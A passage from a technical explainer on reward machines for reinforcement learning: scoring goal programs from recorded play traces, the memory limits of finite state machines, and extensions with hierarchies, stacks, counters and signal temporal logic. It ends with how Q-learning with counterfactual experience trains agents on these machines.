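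4. Advance each partial match if the state meets the next condition, leave it where it is if the state still meets the current one, and otherwise reset it.
5. When a match is complete, record which preference it belongs to, which objects took part and when it happened.
6. Apply the scoring rule to the recorded matches.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat for every state until the trace ends or a terminal condition stops the game.

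A partial match for the throw into the bin has three stages: waiting, holding and flying. The next table shows these stages for one ball over two throws. The agent lands the first throw, takes the ball out of the bin and misses with the second.

| Throw | State | Agent holds ball | Ball moving | Ball in bin | Partial match | Matches so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 1 | yes | no | no | waiting → holding | 0 |
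| Successful | 2 | yes | no | no | holding → holding | 0 |
| Successful | 3 | no | yes | no | holding → flying | 0 |
| Successful | 4 | no | yes | yes | flying → flying | 0 |
| Successful | 5 | no | no | yes | flying → waiting | 1 |
| Missed | 6 | yes | no | no | waiting → holding | 1 |
| Missed | 7 | no | yes | no | holding → flying | 1 |
| Missed | 8 | no | yes | no | flying → flying | 1 |
| Missed | 9 | no | no | no | flying → waiting | 1 |

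In state 4, the ball is in the bin but still bouncing, so the match is not complete until state 5. The match covers states 2 to 5 because only the last state in which the ball is held counts. In state 9, the ball has stopped outside the bin, which fits neither the flight nor the landing, so the partial match resets and the interpreter records nothing.

A reset can take the partial match back to holding instead of waiting. If the agent catches the ball in mid-air, the flight has failed, but the match returns to holding because the agent has the ball and can begin a new throw. If the ball stops on the floor and something later knocks it into the bin, there is no match, because the pause on the floor broke the run.

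The code for the predicates plays the same role as the labelling function in an ordinary reward machine. Predicates are easier to evaluate from these traces than from camera images, because the traces contain the full state of the simulator. But someone still has to decide how close two objects must be to count as "near" or "adjacent". The 98 programs use those two predicates 147 times, and a different cut-off distance could change a trace's score.

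### From matches to points

Suppose a player makes four throws at one bin: a dodgeball goes in, a golf ball goes in, the same dodgeball goes in again, and the golf ball misses. Each ball comes to rest before the player picks up the next. At five points each, the total depends on the counting rule:

| Counting rule | What it counts | Dodgeball in | Golf ball in | Dodgeball in | Golf ball missed | Total |
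|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count` | every match | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| `count-once` | whether there was any match | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| `count-once-per-objects` | each different combination of objects | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

`count-once-per-objects` prevents a player from repeatedly scoring with the easiest ball. The rule applies to individual objects rather than kinds of object, so using a second dodgeball for the third throw would have brought the total to 15.

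Of the other rules, one counts matches only if the objects end up in different places, and another only if they end up in about the same place. A third uses a number measured during the match, so a game could award more points for a longer throw. A program can also create a separate version of a preference for each kind of object. If dodgeballs earn 5 points and golf balls 10, the same four throws score 20.

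The scoring rule can combine counts. To discourage wild throwing, a designer could add a second preference that matches any throw that comes to rest, wherever it lands, and subtract one point for each match. The four throws would then score 15 − 4 = 11. Terminal conditions can also change the score. If the game ends when the score reaches 10, the third throw happens after the end and the total under `count` is 10.

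The rule `count` only counts matches whose runs of states do not overlap. Suppose a player picks up the golf ball while the dodgeball is still rolling in the bin. The two throws share some states, so on a literal reading `count` counts only one of them. A separate rule, `count-overlapping`, counts both.

Davidson and colleagues are inconsistent about when the score comes out. In one passage, a program gives a score only when the player completes a matching throw. In another, the interpreter emits a reward whenever the player meets the scoring conditions. In a third, it goes through the trace and emits the trace's score. The total for the four throws is the same whether the interpreter emits 5, 5, 5 and 0 as the throws finish or 15 at the end.

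In other games, the timing matters. Nobody can score an `at-end` preference until the game is over. Multiplication can also make the value of an action depend on what the player does later. In one game that the researchers' model generated, every dodgeball thrown earns 1 point, and each one that lands in the bin earns another 40 points for every credit card or CD in the bin. A player who lands two dodgeballs in a bin with no cards or CDs has 2 points. If the player then adds a CD, the total rises to 82.

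None of this matters much for scoring a finished recording, where only the total counts. But an agent in training would need to know when each reward arrives. It would also need the record of past matches as part of its machine state, and because that record has no fixed size, the interpreter may no longer be a finite state machine.

### Did the programs capture what people meant?

The researchers translated all 98 games into programs by hand. They looked for ideas that recurred in the descriptions, added them to the language, translated more games and revised the language again. They acknowledge that the translation is somewhat arbitrary. For example, "Throw the ball into the bin" leaves open whether a ball that bounces out again should count. The program above doesn't count it, because it requires the ball to come to rest inside the bin.

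Davidson and colleagues checked the translations by running every participant's traces against all 98 programs. They had asked participants to try to achieve their own goals, so an inventor's traces should usually satisfy a program that captures what the inventor meant. The programs have 249 components in total, each a set of setup conditions or a gameplay preference.

At least one participant satisfied 226 of the 249 components, or 91%. The researchers checked the other 23 by hand and judged 11 to be achievable but very hard. The remaining 12 involve rare conditions that the interpreter doesn't implement, so no trace could have satisfied them. Excluding those 12 raises the share to 226 of 237, or 95%.

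Results for people's own games were more mixed. Of the 98 participants, 56 satisfied every component of their own game, 30 satisfied only some, and 12 satisfied none. Some may have tried and failed, and others may not have tried very hard, because the $2 bonus depended on inventing a suitable game and not on playing it. The interpreter may also have missed things that players did. The researchers saw no clear pattern in the games that went unfulfilled. Participants fully satisfied throwing, building and organising games, both simple and complex.

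This is decent evidence that most of the programs describe things people can do in the room, but weaker evidence that they describe what each inventor had in mind, because a translation that is too lenient passes the test more easily than an exact one. If a participant's game was to bounce the ball off the wall into the bin, and the translator left out the wall, anyone who got a ball into the bin would satisfy the program, including the inventor.

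It would help to know how often participants satisfied other people's games, because they should satisfy their own much more often if the programs capture individual intentions. The researchers ran the traces needed for this comparison but do not report it in their validation. The result is hard to predict because the games have a lot in common. Five temporal conditions account for 47.5% of those in the dataset, and the three most common together describe a simple throw into a bin. A participant playing one throwing game may well have satisfied parts of many others.

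The check also leaves out the scores. Its 249 components are setups and preferences, so it doesn't test the counting rules, the arithmetic or the terminal conditions. A program that used `count` where the inventor meant `count-once-per-objects` would still pass. Participants estimated how many points they would score in their own game, but an estimate made before playing is a poor substitute for a person watching the recording and adding up the points.

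The 98 games are also a selected group. Davidson and colleagues dropped six games for being unclear or underspecified, and two more for being too complex to model. One of those two referred directly to the experiment's controls, and the other described several games or levels at once. Dropping them was reasonable for a study of how people build goals, but the results therefore cannot show how well the language would handle whatever games people come up with.

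### Missing a success or inventing one

An interpreter can miss something the player did (a false negative) or count something that never happened (a false positive). Where Davidson and colleagues left out rarely used predicates, they tried to make the interpreter err towards false negatives. A player might then get fewer points than deserved, but should not get points for things they didn't do.

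To err only on the low side, the interpreter would have to refuse a match whenever the result depends on a missing test. Suppose it had no working test for whether the agent faces the bin, and always answered "no". A game that requires facing the bin would never score, which is a false negative, as intended. But a game that forbids facing the bin would always pass that condition, even when the agent breaks the rule.

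Because of the preference for false negatives, the 226 satisfied components are more likely to be an undercount than an overcount, at least as far as the missing predicates are concerned. The preference doesn't correct for a translation that was too lenient, because the interpreter then correctly finds a match for the wrong pattern.

### Checking games that a model invented

The 2025 study is mostly about how people come up with goals, and the researchers built a model that invents new ones. The model combines a fitness function, which estimates how much a program resembles one written for a human game, with a search for programs with high fitness. The fitness function is a weighted sum of 89 features. The researchers trained it to rank the 98 human games above 100,352 corrupted versions, which they made by deleting a random piece of a program and generating a random replacement.

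The search starts from random programs, changes them at random and sorts the results into 2,000 niches according to the kinds of play they contain. It keeps the fittest program found so far in each niche. Generating random programs is not enough on its own, since only 11 out of more than six million passed a basic check for coherence, which tests, for example, whether a program uses every variable it defines.

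The researchers use the traces to check whether goals are feasible, because the goal language's grammar allows impossible ones, such as putting a bin inside a ball. Two of the 89 features measure the proportion of a program's tests that at least one participant has satisfied. One covers single predicates, so "the ball is on the desk" scores higher than "the bed is on the desk". The other covers combinations of predicates, so it can detect when a program requires a ball to be on the desk and on the bed at once. For both features, the researchers count any predicate without working code as feasible, which is the opposite of the interpreter's default. This keeps the model from avoiding such predicates just because nobody implemented them.

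To see how much these two features matter, Davidson and colleagues trained a second version of the model without them. They then ran the interpreter on 2,000 games from each version. A game passed if each of its components was satisfied by at least one trace, not necessarily the same one. With the features, 1,515 games (75.75%) passed, compared with 584 (29.20%) without them.

The comparison is partly circular. The features favour predicates that appear in the 382 traces, and the test checks whether a game's components appear in those same traces, so some of the gap was inevitable. Another experiment avoids this problem because the researchers removed a group of features that don't use the traces. These features measure whether the parts of a game belong together, for example whether its preferences involve the same objects. Without them, the pass rate fell from 75.75% to 61.2%.

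Passing is not quite the same as being playable, either. A component that nobody satisfied may still be possible, as the 11 very hard human ones were. A game can also pass when each of its parts is possible but they cannot all happen together. For example, one player may have put the bin on the bed and another on the floor, but no player can have the same bin in both places at once.

The researchers also used the interpreter to check whether the model was copying. They paired each of 30 human games with the generated game from the same niche. For each game, they found the traces that satisfied at least one of its components. They then calculated each pair's Jaccard similarity, which is the number of traces found for both games divided by the number found for at least one. If 20 traces satisfy part of the human game, 15 satisfy part of the generated one and 9 do both, the similarity is 9 /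 (20 + 15 − 9) ≈ 0.35.

The actual mean was 0.347 and the median 0.180, where identical games would score 1. Only 7 of the 30 pairs shared more than half of their traces. So most of the generated games require noticeably different behaviour, even though they belong to the same niche. The measure is rough because it ignores the scoring rules. It would treat two games that award points for the same throws as identical, even if one used `count` and the other `count-once`.

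One hundred new participants rated human games and their generated partners about equally. They also rated generated games from niches that no human game occupied. For all the games, they read descriptions that GPT-4 had helped to write from the programs, not the inventors' own words. On a five-point scale for how human-like a game seemed, the averages were 2.81 for the human games, 2.67 for their partners and 2.12 for the other generated games. The difference between the human games and their partners was not statistically significant on this or any of the other six questions, which included how fun and how understandable the games were.

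The ratings behind that result may not be sensitive enough to detect a modest difference, because the raters agreed with one another only slightly and even real human games scored below the middle of the scale for being human-like. The average for the third group is also slightly inflated, because the researchers left out ten of its games that had very low fitness.

Some of the generated games make no sense as goals. One awards points for throwing balls but takes points away when they land in the bin. The interpreter can score a trace under that program just as it can under any other, because it only compares the recorded events with the program's requirements.

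The researchers did not train an agent on any of the programs, but they suggest that such richer goals could help artificial agents explore and adapt to new environments. They also hope that goal programs can help explain how people work out what someone else is trying to do. *Goal inference using reward-producing programs in a novel physics environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) offers a proof of concept for inferring a goal from behaviour.

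## Goals that need more than a finite state machine

The interpreter for goal programs can keep an arbitrarily long record of past matches, but a reward machine has only a fixed number of states. That is enough for delivering coffee, but not for "put back as many items as you took" if there is no limit on how many items the agent can take.

### Where the limit lies

Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the limit in terms of regular expressions. A regular expression is a pattern built from single steps by putting patterns in sequence, choosing between them, or repeating one any number of times. For example, "any steps, then a step with coffee, then any steps" matches every history in which the agent has fetched coffee. A reward machine can express a reward if a finite set of such patterns sorts all histories into classes, and the reward for the current step depends only on that step and the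 class of the history before it. The number of classes must be finite, though each may contain infinitely many histories.

No finite state machine can correctly reward an agent for putting back as many items as it took. Let the events be "take", "put" and "finish", with a reward of 1 at "finish" if the numbers of takes and puts match, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a machine with 100 states could do this, and consider the 101 runs that begin with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 100 takes. At least two of them must leave the machine in the same state, say those with three and eight takes. If three puts and a finish then follow in both runs, the reward should be 1 after three takes and 0 after eight, but the machine has to give the same reward in both. The same argument works for any finite number of states.

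It assumes that the environment state doesn't already show the answer. If the items come from a shelf and the state includes what is on it, the event "the shelf is full again" is enough.

If at most five items can be waiting to be returned at once, the task needs only six counter states, one for each count from 0 to 5. Each take moves the machine up one state, each put moves it down one, and "finish" gives the reward only in state 0. The agent can still take and return thousands of items in total. A time limit also bounds the count. A run of 1,000 steps contains at most 1,000 takes, so 1,001 counter states are enough.

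A finite state machine can express some goals only if it is impractically large. In the coffee-and-mail machine, each additional item doubled the number of states. In general, k subtasks in any order need 2^k progress states, so ten need 1,024, whereas ten in a fixed order need only 11. No smaller machine would work, because if any two of these states were merged, the merged state would not show which subtasks were left. With the office grid's 108 cells and four actions, 1,024 progress states require 442,368 Q-values.

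### Which scoring rules fit

Suppose a goal program uses `count` to award five points for every ball in the bin. For one ball, a reward machine needs only three states, one for each stage of a partial match (waiting, holding and flying), and it gives a reward of 5 whenever a match is complete. It doesn't have to count the matches, because the return adds up the rewards. After a thousand successful throws, the return is 5,000 and the machine still has three states. The return equals the program's score only without discounting (γ = 1).

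The other scoring rules that Davidson and colleagues define need more memory:

| Scoring rule | Extra memory needed | Possible with finitely many states? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed points per match | none | yes |
| Points for the first match only | one yes-or-no record | yes |
| Points once per combination of objects | one yes-or-no record per combination | yes, for a fixed set of objects |
| Points only for matches in new places | every place used so far | only if positions are rounded to a finite grid |
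| Best result over several objects | how far each object is behind the leader | only if the counts are limited |
| One count divided by another | both counts | only if the counts are limited |
| Bonus if two counts are equal | the difference between them | only if the counts are limited |

Rewarding each combination of objects only once can take a lot of memory. With ten balls and one bin, there are ten combinations, so there are 1,024 possible records of which ones have already been rewarded. With three bins, there are 30 combinations and more than a billion possible records.

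The rule `external-forall-maximize` scores only the object with the best result. If a player throws a dodgeball and a golf ball, only the better ball's hits count. When the dodgeball has three hits, the golf ball adds nothing to the score until its fourth. With eight dodgeball hits, it adds nothing until its ninth. The machine therefore has to store the dodgeball's lead, which can grow without limit. Giving the whole reward at the end of the game would not help, because the machine would still need the lead then. If neither ball can have more than five hits, the lead is between −5 and 5, so 11 states are enough.

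Division is harder still. Suppose the score is the number of hits divided by the number of throws. A player with one hit in two throws and a player with ten hits in twenty both have a score of 0.5, but another hit adds about 0.17 to the first player's score and only about 0.02 to the second's. As the game goes on, the score changes by ever smaller amounts. A simple reward machine has finitely many edges with one number on each, so it cannot produce all these amounts.

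A reward machine can multiply a count by a constant. One game the researchers' model generated multiplies a count by 0.4, which a reward machine can do by giving 0.4 for each match. It can't multiply two unlimited counts, for the same reason that it can't divide them. Giving a bonus when two counts are equal is the same problem as checking whether you put back as many items as you took.

Scoring a throw by distance can also take more memory than a finite state machine has. If the program measures the ball's distance from the player when the ball lands, a general reward machine can calculate the points from the current step. But if the program measures the player's distance from the bin when the ball leaves the player's hand, the machine has to store that number until the ball lands, and a finite set of states can't represent infinitely many possible distances.

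Anyone who wants to train an agent on goals like these has to limit the counts or give the machine more memory.

### Machines that call other machines

Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, let one reward machine call another, much as a computer program calls a subroutine. One of their test environments is a grid where the agent makes things from materials. Making a book requires paper and leather, in either order, and then one more event. Paper and leather each require two events in sequence. The main machine for the book calls a paper machine and a leather machine, which other tasks can reuse.

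A call works as follows:

1. An edge of the calling machine names the machine to call and a condition on the events. If the current events meet the condition and also allow the called machine to take its first step, the call begins.
2. The software adds the call to a list, the call stack, along with the state to return to.
3. The called machine reads events until it reaches an accepting state.
4. The software removes the call from the stack and moves the calling machine to the return state.

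If any machine reaches a rejecting state, the whole task fails. No machine may call itself, directly or through other machines, so the call stack has a maximum depth and finitely many possible contents. The hierarchy therefore has finitely many states, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that an equivalent single machine always exists. Hierarchies shorten the description but cannot express any goal that a single machine cannot.

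A single machine equivalent to a hierarchy of machines that call one another can need exponentially more states and edges as the number of levels grows. For example, if the lowest machine waits for two events in sequence and each machine above it calls the one below twice, ten levels need 20 edges in total. The equivalent single machine needs 1,024 edges, one for each event in the full sequence.

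The researchers compared hand-written hierarchies with the smallest equivalent single machines on three tasks, in a 13 by 13 grid of four rooms with lava in each. Agents with the hierarchy learned faster on the two harder tasks and at about the same rate on the easiest. The advantage was limited in environments without lava, where the agent could reach the goal whichever calls it chose, and in a smaller grid, where rewards were easy to find. Hierarchies also helped software that learns machines from traces. It learned a hierarchy for the book task in a few minutes at most, but could not feasibly learn a useful single machine.

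The training method optimises each call separately, so the combined behaviour may not be the best for the whole task. Someone also has to divide the task into machines, or software has to learn how to divide it.

### Machines with a stack

If machines could call themselves, the call stack could grow without limit and would act as unlimited memory. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) provides this kind of memory directly by giving a reward machine a stack of symbols, of which it can read only the top one. Each transition and its reward depend on the machine state, the current events and the top symbol. A transition can remove that symbol (a "pop") or put new ones on top (a "push").

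A machine with a stack needs only two states for the goal of putting back as many items as the agent took. One state is for the task in progress and the other is for its end. The stack starts with a marker at the bottom.

| Event | Top of the stack | Change to the stack | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | marker or token | push a token | 0 |
| put | token | pop the token | 0 |
| finish | marker | none | 1 |
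| finish | token | none | 0 |

The stack can also store a sequence. In the researchers' maze task, the agent must find a treasure and then return to the exit by exactly the same route. On the way in, the machine pushes each move onto the stack. On the way back, the correct move is always the reverse of the one on top of the stack, which the machine pops once the agent has reversed it. A finite state machine would need a separate state for every possible route, and there are more than a million routes of ten moves in four directions.

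Unlike hierarchies, stacks add expressive power. Pushdown reward machines can reward any behaviour in a deterministic context-free language, a class of patterns that includes properly nested brackets. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) instead adds counters that cannot go below zero, and lets transitions depend on whether each counter is zero. One counter is weaker than a stack, but two or more can compute anything a computer program can. One counter is enough to store the dodgeball's lead over the golf ball. The division problem also requires calculating the reward from the counts, because adding up fixed rewards from a finite set of edges cannot produce every fraction.

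The extra memory also makes training harder. An agent whose policy depends on the full stack may have to learn separately for every possible stack, and the number of possible stacks can grow exponentially with the length of the run. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also train policies that depend on only the top k symbols, while the machine still uses the whole stack to compute rewards. In the maze, k = 1 leaves at most five possibilities: one of four directions on top, or an empty stack.

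An agent that sees only the top symbols of the stack may be unable to learn the best policy. In one experiment, the stack held between one and five paint stains, and the agent had to order the right amount of soap. Agents that saw more symbols did better, and only the agent that saw all five learned the best policy. Varricchione and colleagues offer a test for whether k symbols are enough. It checks whether product states have the same value and the same best actions when they differ only below the top k symbols. Passing the test guarantees that k symbols are enough, but k symbols can be enough even when the test fails. In the maze, for example, if the reward comes at the exit and γ is below 1, a longer route back has a lower value even when the top symbol is the same. The test then fails for k = 1, although the top symbol always shows the right move back.

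In experiments, agents usually learned faster when they saw less of the stack. On mazes of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells, the agent that saw only the top symbol learned the task every time, while the agent that saw the full stack learned only the smallest maze. Agents with counters learned at most the smallest. The comparison with counters is not entirely fair, because their machine had to encode the whole route as a number by adding small fixed amounts, which took exponentially many operations. A limit on each episode's running time probably cut many of their episodes short.

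Another task required counting. The agent had to visit cell A until it turned into cell B, and then visit cell C as many times as it had visited A. The top-symbol agent learned this, as did an agent with a counter and counterfactual experience. A full-stack agent and an agent with a counter but no counterfactual experience had only begun to improve by the end of training. The number of visits to A has no upper limit, but each visit has a one-in-two chance of being the last, so a finite machine that counts to ten would be right in about 99.9% of runs.

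The researchers also tested agents on longer tasks than those they had trained on. Agents trained on four deliveries at a time eventually learned to complete eight consistently, provided they used a hierarchical training method.

In a task with moving balls, the agent had to touch eight numbered balls and then respond to whether each number was odd or even, in reverse order. An agent with a pushdown machine did much better than two agents without one, one of which had a neural network with memory. This is good evidence that having a machine helps the agent, but not that the machine needs a stack, because a finite machine with a few hundred states can store eight odd-or-even values. None of the experiments included an ordinary reward machine with a cap on its memory, so they don't show how much a stack improves on one.

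### Speeds, distances and deadlines

A driving goal may depend on how fast a car goes, how close it gets to other cars and for how long. Signal temporal logic (STL) can express such conditions by replacing yes-or-no events with inequalities such as "speed > 25" and adding time limits to temporal operators. For example, F[0,30] means "at some point within the next 30 time units".

STL also measures how well a trace satisfies a formula with a number called robustness, which is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. A speed of 28 satisfies "speed > 25" with a robustness of 3, and a speed of 24 has a robustness of −1. "And" and "always" take the lowest value, while "or" and "eventually" take the highest. If the speeds over three steps are 28, 26 and 27, "always above 25" has a robustness of 1. Using robustness directly as a reward causes the familiar problem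 that the reward depends on the whole history.

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, keep the finite machine and use STL formulas as its events. The labelling function uses the recent history instead of a single step. For example, an event can mean that the car has been too close to another for ten steps in a row. Since the rest of the run is unknown, the software calculates the lowest and highest robustness the formula could end up with. An event can require the lowest value to be above a threshold, so that nothing later can change the outcome.

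This makes goals easier to write but adds little expressive power if the formulas have fixed time limits and the agent observes the world at regular steps. An ordinary reward machine with the event "too close" could count ten steps with a few extra states. With formulas, the machine needs fewer states because the labelling function counts the steps.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues tested the method on a grid where the agent must pick up a key and then open a door. They trained five agents with the machine and five without it on each of seven grid sizes. On the largest, 12 by 12, agents with the machine took 27 steps on average, and those without it took 926. The averages and spreads suggest that only one of the five agents without the machine learned the task. On the 7 by 7 grid, the two groups barely differed. The task needs just two stages and a final state, so the result is mostly evidence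 for reward machines in general rather than for STL.

A second experiment is a better test of the formulas. The agent had to balance a pole on a cart while moving to region A on the left and then to region B on the right. It earned 1 per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 in B. Some agents kept earning 2 per step and never went to B. The researchers added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. All ten agents trained with this machine reached a total reward of around 3,000, while some trained without it stayed at around 800.

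*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates whole STL formulas, including nested ones, into machines with clocks, and allows the time between observations to vary. This adds expressive power. For example, if every alarm must be followed by a check exactly ten seconds later, the machine has to store the time of every alarm in the last ten seconds, and there is no limit to how many there can be.

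The machine stores this information in a list, where each entry has a clock and a set of weights for the possible stages of the task. In one example, the agent must reach the region between positions 3 and 5, and from then on return within one time unit whenever it leaves. Positions near the edge count as partly inside, so the machine favours behaviour with some margin for error. At 3.1, the agent counts as 60% inside. The machine divides the remaining 40% equally between the general rule, which still applies to later departures, and a new entry whose clock starts at zero. The reward is proportional to the total weight in accepting stages, which here is 80%.

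The list can grow without limit, so Bozkurt and colleagues assume a maximum number of entries. Once the list is full, the machine discards new entries and counts their weight as failure. This can deny the agent a reward it deserves but cannot reward a missed deadline. The list may also be longer than necessary. In the example, one return to the region meets every outstanding deadline, so the machine would only need to store the oldest one.

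They prove that a policy with the highest possible return, 1, satisfies the formula with probability 1. This guarantee applies only when the agent earns the full reward at every step. For "reach A, then B" on its own, the agent earns nothing until it has reached both. With the settings of their worked example, taking 30 steps to reach both limits the return to about 0.74, even if the agent succeeds every time.

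The researchers tested the method in several simulated control environments. The agent had to move a measured quantity above 3 and then below −3, return it to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps each time, and always keep it between −6 and 6. Agents with the new machines learned faster and satisfied long goals more often than agents with rewards based on robustness. This is evidence that the list is a more practical memory than a long record of past states. However, the task doesn't need unlimited memory, because a finite machine with around a hundred states could track progress and the oldest deadline.

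## Training an agent on a reward machine

The simplest way to train an agent on a reward machine is to run a standard algorithm on product states, which pair the environment state with the machine state. This is the baseline for more specialised methods. In one of them, counterfactual experience, the agent learns more from each step by working out what the machine would have done in each of its other states.

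### Q-learning on product states

Q-learning is a standard training method that keeps a table of estimated Q-values, one for every state and action. With a reward machine, each entry q(s, u, a) belongs to an environment state s, a machine state u and an action a. After each step, the agent calculates a target for the entry it has just used:

target = r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′), taking the maximum over the next actions a′

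This is the reward from the step plus the discounted value of the best action in the next product state. If the step ends the run, the target is just r. The agent then moves the entry part of the way towards the target:

q(s, u, a) ← q(s, u, a) + α (target − q(s, u, a))

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves. With α = 0.5, it moves halfway. The full loop, adapted from Toro Icarte and colleagues, looks like this:

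```
set every q(s, u, a) to 0
for each run:
    s = starting environment state
    u = u0
    until s or u is terminal:
        a  = usually the action with the highest q(s, u, a), sometimes a random one
        take action a and observe s′
        u′ = δu(u, L(s, a, s′))
        r  = δr(u)(s, a, s′)
        move q(s, u, a) towards its target
        s = s′
        u = u′
```

The random actions matter because an agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never try a better one.

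The baseline treats product states as unrelated, so the agent has to learn its way around the same corridors separately with and without coffee. In the coffee task, every entry also stays at 0 until the first complete delivery, because no other step gives a reward.

### Replaying a step from every machine state

In their revised account, Toro Icarte and colleagues propose a method called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM). After each real step, the software goes through all the non-terminal machine states. For each one, it works out where the machine would have gone and what reward it would have given. The agent then learns from all of these examples. In the loop above, this replaces the line that updates q(s, u, a):

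```
        for every non-terminal machine state v:
            v′ = δu(v, L(s, a, s′))
            r  = δr(v)(s, a, s′)
            move q(s, v, a) towards its target, using r, s′ and v′
```

The method works because the software can compute v′ and r from the machine's rules, without taking another step in the environment, and because the environment's response does not depend on the machine state. For example, moving down from (4,5) leads to the office at (4,4) with or without coffee. The observed s′ is therefore a fair sample of what would have happened from any other machine state.

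Suppose the agent reaches the office before it has coffee. All entries are 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The last step, down from (4,5), has the label {office} and produces two updates:

| Machine state before the step | Next machine state | Reward | Target | New value of "down" at (4,5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 (no coffee yet) | u0 | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 + 0.5 × (0 − 0) = 0 |
| u1 (has coffee) | done | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5 |

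The baseline would make only the first update, which changes nothing. With CRM, the agent also learns that this move is worth making once it has coffee.

If the agent walks the same route again, from (4,6) down to the office, the "has coffee" entry for going down from (4,6) rises from 0 to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the entry for going down from (4,5) rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The agent has still never held a coffee, but it has learned the last two moves of the delivery. When it does find the coffee and steps back to (4,6), going down already has a higher value than the other moves from there.

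The "no coffee yet" entries start to rise later, once the agent has fetched coffee and value has spread back to the coffee machine's cell. With enough training, the entry for going left from (4,6) without coffee approaches 0.9³ = 0.729, the discounted return of the four-step coffee run.

CRM lets the agent learn the stages of a task in any order. In the patrol task, the baseline agent gets no reward until it has visited A, B, C and D in sequence, whereas an agent using CRM can learn how to finish the patrol from any visit to D. CRM does not help the agent find the coffee for the first time, because the agent still chooses actions using the entries for its actual machine state, which are all 0.

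Some of the replayed examples describe situations that cannot occur. For instance, if the environment state records that the mail is still in its tray, the machine cannot be in a state that means the agent has already collected it. When the learned values are stored in a table, these updates waste computation but do no harm. A worse problem arises when the environment state omits something that affects how the environment responds. If a full cup slows the robot and the state does not record whether the cup is full, steps taken without coffee are misleading examples of steps taken with it.

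### Why it converges

Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning with CRM converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps a table of Q-values and visits every state-action pair infinitely often. The proof is short because it reuses Watkins and Dayan's 1992 proof for ordinary Q-learning, which requires the next state in each example to occur with its true probability. Replayed examples meet this condition because s′ comes from a real step and the machine's rules determine the rest.

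All the examples from one step share the same s′, so an unlikely outcome affects the entries for every machine state at once. This makes the entries' errors correlated but doesn't bias them. If the environment is random, the learning rate must shrink gradually, or the entries will keep fluctuating.

CRM makes the condition about visits easier to meet. Each real step updates the entries for every machine state, so the agent only has to keep trying every action in every environment state. With the baseline, it must do this at every stage of the task, including late stages that it rarely reaches at first.

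CRM also works with neural networks, which agents need when there are too many states for a table, but the convergence guarantee no longer holds. Adjusting a network to fit one product state also changes its estimates for others. A deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates Q-values, has no convergence guarantee even on an ordinary task, so adding CRM does not lose one. DQN trains on random batches of past steps from a store called a replay buffer, and CRM adds its replayed examples to that buffer. CRM works the same way with DDPG, a related method for continuous actions such as steering angles.

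### The earlier version, QRM

Toro Icarte and colleagues used the same idea in their 2018 paper on reward machines, in a method they called Q-learning for reward machines (QRM). QRM keeps a separate value function for each machine state and updates all of them after every step. When a step would move the machine from u0 to u1, the function for u0 takes its target from the function for u1.

With tables, QRM and CRM do the same calculations, because CRM's single table can be split by machine state into QRM's separate tables. With neural networks, QRM needs one network per machine state, while CRM trains a single network that takes the machine state as an input. CRM is much easier to program and did slightly better in the researchers' experiments with neural networks.

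The 2018 version also shares experience between tasks. In the office building, an agent can alternate between delivering coffee, patrolling, and delivering both coffee and mail. The three machines have 13 states in total by the 2018 definition, and every step updates all 13 value functions. An agent that passes the office on patrol therefore gets better at deliveries too. The researchers prove that QRM converges to an optimal policy for every task when the value functions are stored in tables.

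### Why the training method must be off-policy

An off-policy method can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. Q-learning is off-policy because its target uses the best next action, whatever the agent does next. CRM needs this property because the agent chose each action for its real machine state and might have chosen differently in other machine states.

On-policy methods learn from runs of the current policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used example, makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. Suppose the current policy at (4,6) goes left 90% of the time without coffee, and down 90% of the time with it. If the software replayed the steps without coffee as steps with coffee, 90% of them would go left, and PPO would wrongly treat them as a sample of what the agent does with coffee.

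On-policy methods can still use the baseline because they handle product states like any other states. For example, Varricchione and colleagues used PPO to train agents on pushdown reward machines in their one continuous environment.

*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) adapts counterfactual experience to PPO and similar methods. These methods need the total reward that followed each action, so isolated steps are not enough. Its software therefore relabels whole runs. It picks a different starting state for the reward machine, keeps the recorded environment states and actions, and recomputes every later machine state from the labels. In the coffee example, the direct run to the office would become a complete successful delivery if the reward machine started in u1.

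The paper uses a related kind of automaton for goals that never end, and tests PPO on three tasks with continuous actions, with and without relabelled runs. Adding the relabelled runs clearly sped up learning on the two tasks that involved moving around a plane, but not on the third, driving a car around a circular track. These runs are still off-policy, because the agent chose its actions for other machine states. The paper's theorems are about which objective the agent should maximise, so only the experiments support using relabelled runs with PPO.

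### What it costs, and when it adds nothing

For every real step, CRM makes one update per machine state, which is four updates for the coffee-and-mail machine and 1,024 for a machine that tracks ten subtasks in any order. The extra computation is worthwhile if real steps are slow or expensive, as they are with a physical robot, but less so with a fast simulator. Replayed examples also fill the replay buffer. With 1,024 machine states, only about one example in a thousand would be a real step.

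If the machine also has clocks, the software has to choose which situations to replay. *About Time* (2025) trains agents on machines with time limits and replays each step with other clock values and delays. Its tests on two small environments varied only the clock values and delays, not the machine state. Agents trained with the replayed examples earned higher returns and finished their tasks sooner than agents trained without them.

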